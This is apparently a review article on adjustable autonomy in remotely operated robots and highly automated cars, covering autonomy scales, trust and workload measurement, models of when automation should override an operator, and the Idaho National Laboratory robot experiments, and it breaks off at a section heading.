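# Adjustable autonomy in teleoperated robots and highly automated vehicles: the evidence on performance and operator trust

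## What adjustable autonomy is and how performance and trust are measured

A system has adjustable autonomy when the division of control between the machine and its human operator can change. Engineers use it mostly for robots that work where people cannot safely go, such as collapsed buildings and damaged nuclear plants. Cars that drive themselves part of the time raise many of the same problems. Much of the research is about whether and when the automation should hand control to the human.

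An operator driving a small wheeled robot through a doorway in a distant building typically uses a laptop, a joypad, a mouse and a screen. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) gave their operators this equipment in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*. The operator sees the building only through the screen. Half of it shows video from the robot's front camera, and the other half shows a map with the robot's position, the walls and the obstacles that its laser scanner detects.

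In teleoperation, the operator controls every movement with a joypad and has to judge from a flat image whether the robot will fit through a doorway. In guarded teleoperation, the operator still steers, but software slows or stops the robot when its scanner detects something too close. This helps prevent collisions, but if the safety margin is wider than the available clearance, it can also stop the robot in front of a gap it could have fitted through.

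At the next level up, the robot drives itself and the operator only redirects it, for instance by pushing the joypad towards a doorway when the robot is about to continue down the corridor. With waypoint navigation, the operator clicks on a point beyond the door, and the software plans a path and follows it. In full autonomy, the operator would set only the mission ("search this floor") and the software would choose which doorways to enter.

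A level of autonomy is a position on this range, defined by how much of the task the machine decides and carries out by itself. Few of the robots in this field's experiments have chosen their own goals. Chiou and colleagues, for example, use "autonomy" to mean waypoint navigation, in which a human still chooses every destination.

### The ten-level scale

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known scale of automation levels in 2000. They revised a list that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978 for undersea robots.

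| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Leaves the human a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
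| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The important boundaries are between Levels 5, 6 and 7. At Level 5, the software draws a path through the doorway, and the robot stays put until the operator clicks "yes". At Level 6, the software shows the same path with a countdown, and the robot sets off unless the operator cancels. At Level 7, the robot sets off at once, and the software sends the operator a message afterwards.

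If an operator is busy on the radio and doesn't respond, the robot stays stopped at Level 5 but goes ahead at Level 6. The operator can veto the action at Level 6, but the University of York's guidance on human control of AI notes that people can override a machine only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. For example, a five-second countdown is too short for an operator who needs ten seconds to find the robot on the map.

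Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that one number is rarely enough to describe a system. They split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a system can have a different level of automation for each. In guarded teleoperation, for example, the operator chooses the route without help, which is Level 1, but the emergency stop is at Level 7 or above because the software brakes and the operator finds out afterwards.

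### Who moves the robot and who changes the level

In an adjustable system, the way human and machine inputs combine at a given moment can vary independently of who may change that combination.

In shared control, both inputs act on the same motion at the same time. Chiou and colleagues describe it with a formalism from Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa. Write U for the operator's command, P for the command that the software computes from its prediction of what the operator wants, and a for a weight between 0 and 1. In its simplest form the robot then executes

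(1 − a)U + aP.

With a = 0 the operator has full control, and with a = 1 the software does. In between, the robot follows a mixture of their commands, and the weight can change from moment to moment with the situation. Blending two good commands can produce a bad one. If the operator steers left around a pillar while the software steers right, an even blend drives the robot straight into the pillar. Guarded teleoperation is a limited form of shared control in which the software contributes only near obstacles.

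Traded control uses only the two ends of that range. Either the human or the machine is in charge, and control passes between them. This makes it clearer who is steering, but every handover takes time, and someone has to notice when one is due.

The word "shared" causes confusion. The robot in the Idaho National Laboratory experiments had teleoperation, safe, shared and autonomous modes. In shared mode, the robot drove and the operator could redirect it, without any continuous blending of human and robot control.

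The literature distinguishes three arrangements for who may change the level of autonomy. Under human-initiative control, only the operator can switch levels, usually with a button on the joypad. Under robot-initiative control, only the software can, for example when the robot's progress falls well behind a path planner's estimate. Under mixed-initiative control, both can, and in the system Chiou and colleagues built, either could also override the other's switch.

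Authors use different names for these arrangements. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) reserves "adjustable" for systems in which only the human switches the level of autonomy and "sliding" for those in which only the machine does. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) uses "adaptable" when the human chooses the level and "adaptive" when the machine does. Adjustable autonomy in the broad sense covers all of them. The 2018 paper also reports the standard objection to letting only the human switch, which is that deciding when to change level adds work and tends to be needed when the operator is already busy.

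### Cars and their remote operators

The usual reference for road vehicles is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. It defines these levels using two main terms. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as motorways in dry weather.

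At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both, while the driver supervises. At Level 3 it performs the whole driving task within its domain, but a driver must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state without human help, and a Level 5 system has no restricted domain. Studies of "highly automated" cars mostly concern Levels 3 and 4. The SAE levels do not correspond to those of the ten-level scale from 2000, because they grade which parts of driving the system performs and who has to act when it reaches its limits, while the older scale grades how much say the human has over each action.

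A driverless car can still have a human operator in a control centre. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes in real time. In remote assistance, they answer a question or propose a path while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the human's input enters the vehicle's system. Input is assistance if it enters where the software perceives the scene or plans the route, and driving if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators.

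A remote operator's equipment doesn't determine whether they are driving the car or assisting it. Suppose the car has stopped because its software has classed a shadow as an obstacle. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals might "drive" over the shadow on the screen, and the software might use this input only to conclude that the road is clear. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, that operator has assisted the car rather than driven it.

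### Three cases of deference

"The automation should defer to the human" can mean at least three things, and a design may satisfy only some of them.

Human-initiative and mixed-initiative control differ in who can change the robot's level of autonomy. If the operator switches to manual control, the robot always stays in manual under human-initiative control, but under mixed-initiative control the software may switch it back a moment later.

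Commands from the operator and the robot can conflict even when the level of autonomy is settled. If the operator pushes the joypad forward and the scanner reports an obstacle just ahead, a guarded robot stops. Shi and colleagues describe how either side can override the other in remotely operated cars. Vehicle-side software can block a steering input that would lead to a collision, but a remote assistant who marks an area as drivable can also cause the car to disregard an object it had detected there, which weakens its protection against collisions. Shi and colleagues therefore require the assistant to keep watching whenever such an input takes the car outside its design domain.

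An operator may not respond to a request because they are busy, missed it, or cannot answer. Chiou and colleagues mention lost communications and an incapacitated operator as situations in which no human can switch the level of autonomy. The machine can then wait, carry on, or do something cautious, such as the controlled stop that Shi and colleagues list for a car that loses its connection. An ordinary guarded robot lets the operator choose the level, overrides the operator near walls, and stands still when it receives no command, so it is hard to classify as either deferential or not.

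The automation can err in each case. It can yield to a human who has misjudged the gap on the video and drives the robot into the frame. It can override a human who was right, because the "obstacle" was dust in front of the scanner or a curtain that the operator could see was harmless. Or it can wait for a human who is absent while the battery runs down or the car stands in a live traffic lane. Any change that makes overriding rarer will let more human mistakes through, unless the software also gets better at detecting whether the human is right. How much the automation should defer therefore depends on how often each party is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does, both of which have to be measured.

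### Measuring performance and workload

For navigation, experimenters usually start with completion time and the number of collisions. Neither is enough alone, since an operator can finish quickly by driving recklessly or avoid collisions by driving too cautiously. Chiou and colleagues therefore also computed a combined score, which adds ten seconds to the completion time for each collision. A run of 380 seconds with two collisions then scores 400, the same as a collision-free run of 400 seconds. They took the ten-second penalty from a convention in robot competitions. In a building full of unstable rubble, a single collision could end the mission, and a penalty large enough to reflect that might reverse the ranking of two control modes, so the separate figures are worth checking whenever a study leads with a combined score.

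Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed a wider set of measures. One is the share of the mission the robot completes at its intended level of autonomy, so a robot designed for full autonomy that needs a human for 20% of a task is 80% effective. Another is the ratio of operator time to robot time, so five minutes of planning for an hour of driving gives 1 to 12. A third, neglect tolerance, is how long an operator can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. They also suggested testing whether operators pick the right level of autonomy, by setting up events that a robot can get through only at a particular level.

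Their most useful measure for silence is intervention response time, which they divide into the time it takes to deliver the robot's request and the time the operator takes to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. The network or the display may cause a slow response, and telling operators to be more alert would not fix either problem.

Steinfeld and colleagues also warn that factors other than who is in control can affect the results. Delay and low bandwidth make direct driving harder, and a robot that takes several seconds to compute a path makes waypoint navigation look slow. A comparison between levels of autonomy is therefore always partly a comparison between a particular video link and a particular planner, which matters a good deal for experiments that used navigation software from fifteen or twenty years ago.

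Workload has to be measured separately, because two operators can finish in the same time with very different amounts of strain. One method is to give operators a secondary task. Chiou and colleagues showed operators pairs of drawings of three-dimensional objects and asked whether each pair showed the same object rotated or mirror images. Comparing the speed and accuracy of the answers with a baseline from doing the drawing task alone indicates how much attention operators have left while controlling the robot. Researchers can also use the task to increase workload deliberately and test whether the automation compensates.

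The result means little unless all participants prioritize the two tasks in the same way. Chiou and colleagues told participants to put the drawings first and to drive only if they could manage both. In their earlier work, participants had to do both tasks as well as they could, and they would ignore the drawings or answer at random to get back to driving.

The other method is to have people rate their own workload. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire filled in after a trial, has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how successful the person felt. The full version weights the ratings by their importance to the person, while the "raw" version averages them. Higher scores mean more perceived workload. Contreras and colleagues found that research on mobile robots with arms still relies mainly on such subjective measures. The two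 methods can disagree for good reasons. For example, an operator who has stopped watching the robot may report a low workload, and the questionnaire alone can't show whether the task actually became easier.

### Measuring trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and most of the field uses this definition. An operator who can predict exactly what the robot will do, or who loses nothing if it fails, does not need to trust it.

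Reliance is how the operator uses the automation, measured, for example, by the share of a trial for which they leave it in control. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because many other factors can also affect reliance. An operator may trust the waypoint planner but still drive through a doorway by hand because setting a waypoint takes longer. Operators may also use a planner they doubt because they need both hands for the radio.

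Self-confidence matters too. In a model by Ji Gao and John Lee that Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, discuss, the operator's preference for automation is the difference

P = T − SC,

where T is trust in the automation and SC is confidence in one's own manual control. Take two operators who both rate their trust at 7 out of 10. If one has a self-confidence of 9 and the other of 4, the model has the first driving by hand and the second handing over, with no difference in trust between them. Perceived risk shifts the decision as well. Trust and reliance do generally rise together, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, but the strength of the link varies widely.

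In experiments on adjustable autonomy, the share of time spent in autonomy can indicate the operator's trust only if the operator controls the switching. Under robot-initiative control, the software determines that share, so it does not measure trust. Under mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the software can switch modes, so researchers have to separate the operator's switches from the software's.

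Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, so higher trust is not always better. Overtrust, which exceeds the machine's capabilities, tends to produce misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, which falls short of the machine's capabilities, tends to produce disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibration can also differ by function. An operator might be right to trust a robot's emergency stop but wrong to trust its position on the map. A trust score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how reliable the robot was.

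Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers cannot observe trust directly and have to infer it from answers, behaviour or bodily signals such as brain activity. Questionnaires are the most common method, and their wording varies. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reproduces a five-item set that goes back to Bonnie Muir. One item is about how predictable the robot's behaviour is from moment to moment, and the last is about how much the person trusts the robot overall. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) used six statements on a five-point scale: two about the robot, two about the operator's self-confidence, and two about whether robot and operator understood each other's intentions.

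Scores from such different instruments are not interchangeable, and Kohn and colleagues criticise the habit of inventing new questions without validating them. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) also cautions that a questionnaire at the end of a session may miss changes from moment to moment. An operator who lost all trust partway through and regained it by the end may give the same final rating as one whose trust never changed.

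### Why the order of conditions matters

People differ greatly in how well they drive a robot, partly because some have spent years playing video games. Many experiments therefore use a within-subject design, in which every participant tries every control mode and is compared with themselves. However, the order of the modes can then affect the results. If everyone starts with teleoperation and ends with waypoint navigation, practice on the course may improve performance in the later mode, or fatigue may worsen it, and researchers cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the mode itself.

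Counterbalancing spreads the effects of practice and fatigue about equally across two modes by having half the participants start with one mode and half with the other. Three modes have six possible orders, and small studies often use only some of them. Even full counterbalancing works only if the first mode affects the second about as much in either order, which is doubtful for trust. Someone who has just watched the software drive the robot into a door frame will remember it in the next trial, while someone who drove by hand first has no such memory. For this reason, some researchers give each mode to a separate group, although this requires more participants to detect the same effect.

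## Theoretical models of when automation should act without the operator

Several researchers have tried to calculate when a machine should act without waiting for its operator. Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich based their calculation on how long a robot can do useful work unattended. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan compared warning a driver with braking or steering for the driver. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, whose blending formula appeared above, tied the machine's share of control to its confidence about what the operator wants.

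### Neglect tolerance

*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, published by Crandall and Goodrich in the early 2000s, treats an operator's inattention to a robot much like a communication delay. It gives delays of about 45 minutes for a signal to go to Mars and back, and half a second between the researchers' laptop and their robot. An operator who turns to a second robot for a minute imposes a one-minute delay on the first, so the methods engineers already use for delay, such as waypoints, also suit inattention.

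How quickly a robot's performance falls when the operator looks away depends on its level of autonomy. Under teleoperation, performance starts high and collapses almost immediately. A fully autonomous robot performs equally well whether or not anyone is watching, but Crandall and Goodrich assumed that its best performance would be lower. Waypoint navigation is in between: the robot does well until it reaches its last waypoint or gets stuck. At any level that still relies on the operator, performance falls faster in cluttered environments.

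Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derived two quantities from these curves. Neglect time (NT), which Steinfeld and colleagues call neglect tolerance, is the average time before an unattended robot's performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the average time the operator must then spend on the robot to restore its peak performance. It includes finding out what the robot is doing, deciding what to do about it, and entering the command.

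One full cycle is a period of attention followed by a period of neglect, so the share of the operator's time that the robot needs is

IT / (IT + NT).

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* calls the share of an operator's time that a robot takes up "robot attention demand". Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds of interaction and then works alone for 30 seconds. It takes up 10/40, or 25%, of the operator's time. During the 30 seconds, the operator could spend 10 seconds on each of three more such robots, for a total of four.

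Four is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the robots do not affect each other and that switching between them takes no time. If the operator needs two extra seconds to decide which robot to serve next, each turn takes 12 seconds and the operator has time for only two robots besides the first. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) discusses later versions of the model that include switching times and the time robots spend waiting because the operator has lost track of them.

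A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. More autonomy can also make instructions harder to give. If the robot in the example could work unattended for 60 seconds but needed 30 seconds of instruction, its share of the operator's time would rise from 25% to 33%.

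When an operator stops responding, the neglect time is how long the robot has before its performance falls below the threshold. If the neglect time is 30 seconds and the operator returns after 50, the robot has performed below the threshold for 20 seconds. If the operator will be away for long, the robot should therefore switch to an autonomy level with a longer neglect time before the current one runs out. The model does not specify who should make that switch. In Crandall and Goodrich's system only the operator could, which is a problem when the switch is needed because the operator is busy elsewhere.

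The curves have some experimental support. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich had 40 people guide simulated robots through mazes while a second robot and arithmetic problems distracted them. With a joystick, performance dropped to zero as soon as the operator turned away. It declined more slowly when operators told the robot which way to turn at the next junction, and slowest when they laid out a trail of markers on the map. Operators could get a neglected robot going again in a few seconds with the joystick, but the other two methods took about ten seconds longer. At most levels of maze complexity, a robot following markers performed about as well on average as one under joystick control, so the assumed penalty for autonomy was small in this case.

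The model predicts less well when operators are under pressure. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) measured the curves with 13 people and used them to predict how quickly 23 people would complete a search with three robots each. The predictions were reasonable except when operators used control methods that demanded a lot of attention in complex mazes. In those cases, the teams did much better than predicted because the operators found ways of coping that violated the model's assumptions. The measurements also showed that, beyond a certain share of the operator's time, further interaction made the robot's performance worse.

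### Machine-initiated trading of authority

Neglect tolerance describes a gradual loss of performance, but a driver who misses a braking car ahead may have only a second or two to react. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use such cases to argue that a machine sometimes has to take control without asking. They argue that the situation determines whether the human should have final authority over the automation, as a common principle of human-centred design requires.

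The analysis covers two situations. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. In the other, the driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. In both, the computer can warn the driver or act itself, and it may be wrong about the road or the driver.

Take the braking case. Let d be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, n the probability that it notices the driver's failure to brake, and h the probability that the driver reacts properly to a warning. If the two kinds of detection fail independently, then

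- a warning prevents the accident with probability d × n × h;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability d × n.

Since h cannot exceed 1, automatic braking is never worse than a warning at preventing the accident. With made-up values of d = 0.95, n = 0.99 and h = 0.7, a warning would prevent about 66% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%. The assumptions nearly guarantee this result, because Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the brakes work reliably whenever the computer triggers them. The assumption of independence is also debatable, since darkness, for instance, could impair both the camera that watches the road and the one that watches the driver.

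False alarms are equally likely with warnings and automatic braking, but the harm differs. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to ignore the next one, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but this would leave the driver less time to react to a warning. Waiting as long as possible therefore suits automatic braking much better.

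The lane change is harder, because the computer has to infer what the driver is about to do, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways the car can then intervene on its own initiative. Under hard protection, it ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under soft protection, it stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can override it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more accidents because it also stops drivers who would have pushed on. But when the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still have made under soft protection.

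Inagaki and Sheridan also make an argument about responsibility. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that if nobody could have reacted in the time available, it may be unwise to blame the driver just because the driver formally had all the authority. This is persuasive for emergency braking, but it gives much less support to overriding an operator who has ten seconds to think and can see something that the sensors cannot.

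The equations also leave out how often hazards occur. If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, a computer that detects 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. Only about 9% of its alarms would signal a real hazard, even though the detector is accurate. Whether the machine should act on such an alarm depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

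### An illustrative expected-loss rule

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed comparing humans and automation by expected value. Their method combines each one's rates of misses and false alarms, how often failures occur, and how bad each outcome is. The rule below illustrates the same idea much more simply, with made-up numbers.

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, and r the chance that the operator responds to it in time. A missed hazard causes a loss L, and a needless intervention costs c. If the machine defers, it loses L only when the hazard is real and the operator fails to respond, so its expected loss is p(1 − r)L. If it acts, it pays c only when there was no hazard, so its expected loss is (1 − p)c. Acting is better when

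p(1 − r)L > (1 − p)c.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards what looks like a stairwell. The probability that it is a stairwell is p = 0.9, and the probability that the operator would stop the robot in time is r = 0.6. A fall has a loss of L = 20, and an unnecessary stop has a loss of c = 1. Deferring to the operator has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.2, while stopping has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the robot should stop without waiting for the operator.

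Now suppose the scanner picks up a faint trace that is probably dust, and the operator is watching closely. With p = 0.05, r = 0.95 and the same losses as before, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.05 from deferring and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from acting, so the robot should leave the decision to the operator.

In both examples the probability of a hazard matters more than the operator's reliability. Deferring would be better in the first only if the operator responded in time in more than 99.4% of cases, and acting would be better in the second only if the operator did so in fewer than 5%. The operator's reliability affects the choice mainly when the probability of a hazard is between those in the two examples. At p = 0.5, the robot should defer to an operator who responds in time in 97% of cases but not to one who does so in 90%.

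The rule assumes that the machine's intervention always works. If it works only with probability s, and the operator can no longer help once the machine has acted, the condition becomes

p(s − r)L > (1 − p)c.

When s is lower than r, the left side is negative and the machine should defer, however high its confidence that there is a hazard. For example, a robot may detect with high confidence that it is about to tip over, yet be less likely to recover than if the operator kept control.

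The inputs also change over time. As a robot approaches the stairwell, its sensors give a better estimate of p, but the operator becomes less likely to respond in time. A robot that was right to wait may therefore have to act a second later. Experimenters have mostly built simpler rules into their robots, such as a priority for each of the robot's goals or, in the system that Chiou and colleagues built, a limit on how far the robot's motion may fall short of the expected motion.

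### Policy blending

The blend (1 − a)U + aP, where U is the operator's command and P is the software's, lets the two share control, so the software need not either act alone or defer. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) proposed that the weight a should depend on the software's confidence in its prediction of what the operator wants.

The software first has to guess the operator's goal. The simplest method picks the closest goal. A better one also calculates how much of a detour the path so far would be for each goal. Suppose a robot has driven 4 metres and is now 4 metres from door A and 5 metres from door B. The direct routes from its starting point were 5 metres to A and 8.5 metres to B. An operator heading for A would have made a 3-metre detour, but one heading for B would have made a detour of only half a metre, so B is the better guess even though A is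 closer.

One simple measure of confidence is

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is now the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which the software has no confidence. The idea behind it is that people seldom get close to things they do not want.

Under this approach, a wrong prediction can lead the software to override the operator. Suppose the operator wants the doorway on the right and pushes the joypad that way at 0.4 metres per second, while the software has predicted the doorway on the left and commands the same speed in the opposite direction. If D is 4 metres and the weight equals the confidence, then at 3 metres from the left doorway a is 0.25 and the robot still moves right, at 0.2 metres per second. At 2 metres, the commands cancel out and the robot does not move sideways. At 1 metre, a is 0.75 and the robot moves left against the operator's command.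 If the software measures d from the robot's own position, each movement towards the wrong doorway raises the confidence and gives the software more control.

Operators can break out of this loop if their resistance lowers the software's confidence. In an experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, eight students used their own arm movements to control a robot arm and grasp one of two objects. When the robot headed for the wrong one, they quickly pulled the other way. The software's confidence then fell, and the robot followed the students' movements again.

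The students tried "timid" help, which gave the robot's input more weight as its confidence grew but never took full control, and "aggressive" help, which took over once the robot's confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average when the robot's prediction was wrong, and in those tasks timid help was clearly better. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, aggressive help was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that aggressive help lost about five times as much time when the robot was wrong as it saved when the robot was right, compared with timid help. The 16% figure is rough, since it comes from only eight participants and one robot arm, and it accounts only for time. Some students preferred timid help on easy tasks even when it was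 slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that, except in contrived cases, the operator can find some input that gets a stuck robot moving. This guarantee is weak because it covers only stuck robots. A robot that keeps driving towards the wrong door regardless of the operator's input also satisfies it.

The weight in the 2012 experiment reflected confidence in the prediction but did not account for how well the operator could do the task unaided. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project on assistive devices uses both kinds of confidence and lets users adjust how the device shares control. People with and without spinal cord injuries made these adjustments by describing the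 changes they wanted.

### Estimating p and r, and reactions to being overruled

None of these models can supply the probabilities it needs. A robot calculates p from its own sensors, so a scanner that registers dust as a wall can produce a confident but wrong estimate. Engineers could check the estimates against what happened, but interventions remove some of the evidence. If the robot stops in front of a supposed obstacle, its log does not show whether it would have hit anything, or whether the operator would have stopped it in time. Estimating r properly requires trials in which the robot does not intervene, and those are safe only in a simulator or where a collision does little damage.

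The operator's reliability also changes with the automation. In a study of 24 drivers, Kamaraj (2023) found that those with high trust in an automated car were less likely to respond to its errors, so r may be lower when a trusted machine fails. Researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech tested 60 drivers in a simulator and found that their ability to react to hazards the automation missed fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). If r in the illustrative rule fell by that proportion, from 0.95 to 0.75, the machine should act once the probability of a hazard passed 17%, instead of 50%.

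Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich observed that users who do not trust a robot intervene much sooner, so the same robot can seem to need more attention from one operator than from another.

The models also assume that each intervention has no effect on the operator's later behaviour. Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept hard protection against an unsafe lane change, although it prevented accidents better than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

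Overruling a driver can also affect how that driver treats other people. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023) found that automatic braking and automatic steering affected coordination between drivers differently, and linked the difference to whether the assistance supports human agency or replaces it. A fixed penalty c for each needless intervention doesn't account for this effect, or for how repeated interventions may change a driver's later behavior. A driver whom the car has wrongly blocked several times may start forcing the wheel out of habit or switch the protection off, and will then be without it when a lane change is unsafe.

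## Experiments that give each operator one fixed level of autonomy

The most direct way to measure the effect of a level of autonomy is to fix it for a whole run and compare runs at different levels. Experimenters choose the level and keep the robot, building, display and task the same. If operators chose the level, they might use autonomy only on the easy stretches, which would make it look better than it is.

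Experiments that fix each operator's level of autonomy can't show whether operators would pick the right level or how much handovers hurt performance. An operator who struggles at one level might have done well if they could have changed it, for example when the robot reached a doorway.

### The Idaho National Laboratory robot

Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) reported three experiments in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, using small wheeled robots that ran the Idaho National Laboratory's control software. The software has four modes. Tele mode is teleoperation, and safe mode is guarded teleoperation. In shared mode, the robot drives, the operator can redirect it, and the software can display short questions, such as whether to pass a blockage on the left or the right. In autonomous mode, the operator only sets tasks, such as patrolling or searching a region.

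The experiments used only the safe and shared modes, so they compare a protected human driver with a robot that accepts corrections. In normal use, operators could switch between all four modes, for example using tele mode to push a door open.

In safe mode, the software continually limits the robot to the highest speed from which it could still stop about two inches from an obstacle, however hard the operator pushes the joystick. If the operator keeps pushing in a blocked direction, the joystick vibrates. Bruemmer and colleagues counted these vibrations as navigational errors.

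For the first experiment, Bruemmer and colleagues recruited 107 visitors at the laboratory's science exposition. The visitors were between 3 and 78 years old, with a mean age of 14, and none had driven a robot remotely before. The researchers assigned them alternately to shared mode or safe mode, with no driving practice. Each visitor had 60 seconds to find up to five objects, including two mannequins and a stuffed dog, in an arena they could see only through the interface. Visitors using shared mode, in which the robot did the driving, found 2.87 objects on average, about half an object more than the 2.35 found by those using safe mode.

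This result is good evidence only about people in their first minute with the joystick, although Bruemmer and colleagues took it as evidence that a robot can navigate better than a human operator. In safe mode, participants had to learn to steer while also panning, tilting and zooming the camera. In shared mode, they could leave the driving to the robot and look around. Trained operators might have done as well in safe mode as in shared mode, or better. The benefit of shared mode did not vary significantly with age, but the adults were as untrained as the children, and splitting 107 people by age group, gender and mode leaves few in each group.

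The video also misled operators. As a robot approaches a doorway, the door frame leaves the camera's view well before the robot has passed through. An operator who already sees the next room may think the robot has cleared the frame and not understand why it has stopped.

The second experiment therefore kept everyone in safe mode and varied the display. At the St. Louis Science Center, 64 visitors, mostly high school students, had three minutes to explore as much of a maze as possible. Everyone had a flat map that the robot drew as it moved. Half also had video, and the other half also had a three-dimensional view made by raising the walls of the flat map.

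The two groups explored about the same amount. Those with the three-dimensional map made an average of 11.00 errors, compared with 14.29 for those with video, and moved the joystick about 14% less. Both groups felt almost equally in control, at 7.2 and 7.1 out of 10. Changing the display thus reduced conflicts with the robot by 23% at the same level of autonomy. The whole interface used 64,000 bits per second of bandwidth with the map, while the video alone used 3 million.

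The third experiment compared the modes again, with 120 volunteers in 20 teams of six, most of them high school students. Two people operated the camera, two drove using the three-dimensional map, and two gave directions from a flat map and a paper plan marked with the positions of three mannequins. A team finished when it had all three in view. Teams in shared mode took 466.8 seconds on average, 27% less than the 641.1 seconds taken by teams in safe mode.

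This experiment provides stronger evidence than the first. The drivers didn't have to operate the camera, so that distraction can't explain why the robot did better. The runs also lasted several minutes, which gave people some time to learn. But each mode had only about ten teams, and no team drove more than once, so the experiment still can't show how the robot would compare with an experienced driver. Some drivers refused their teammates' directions because they thought the robot would choose a better path, while others overrode the robot.

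The error counts are less convincing. Teams made 16.8 errors in shared mode and 25.1 in safe mode, a difference of a third, but most of that gap arises because the shared-mode teams finished sooner. The rates per minute were 2.16 and 2.35, a difference of only 8%. Even that may not mean that drivers in shared mode understood the robot better, because a driver who steers less has fewer chances to push towards a wall. Bruemmer and colleagues also used joystick movements to measure workload, and these fall when the robot does the driving, whether or not the driver can relax.

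### The get-unstuck behaviour

An earlier version of shared mode tried to free the robot automatically when it got stuck. Bruemmer and colleagues report that usability tests by Marble, Bruemmer and Few (2003), in *Lessons learned from usability tests with a collaborative cognitive workspace*, revealed problems with this feature. Most participants felt in control, but some said that the robot's initiative confused them. The researchers saw on video that the robot could start its get-unstuck manoeuvre while the operator was still trying to drive, so the two competed for control.

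The laboratory changed the software so that the robot asks for permission before it starts the manoeuvre. This lowered the behaviour from at least Level 7 to Level 5 on the ten-level scale. The change prevents conflicting commands, but if the operator doesn't answer, the robot stays stuck even when it could have freed itself. The three later experiments didn't compare the two versions, so they don't show how much time the robot lost waiting for permission or how much confusion the change prevented.

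### Assisted driving and the cost of avoiding collisions

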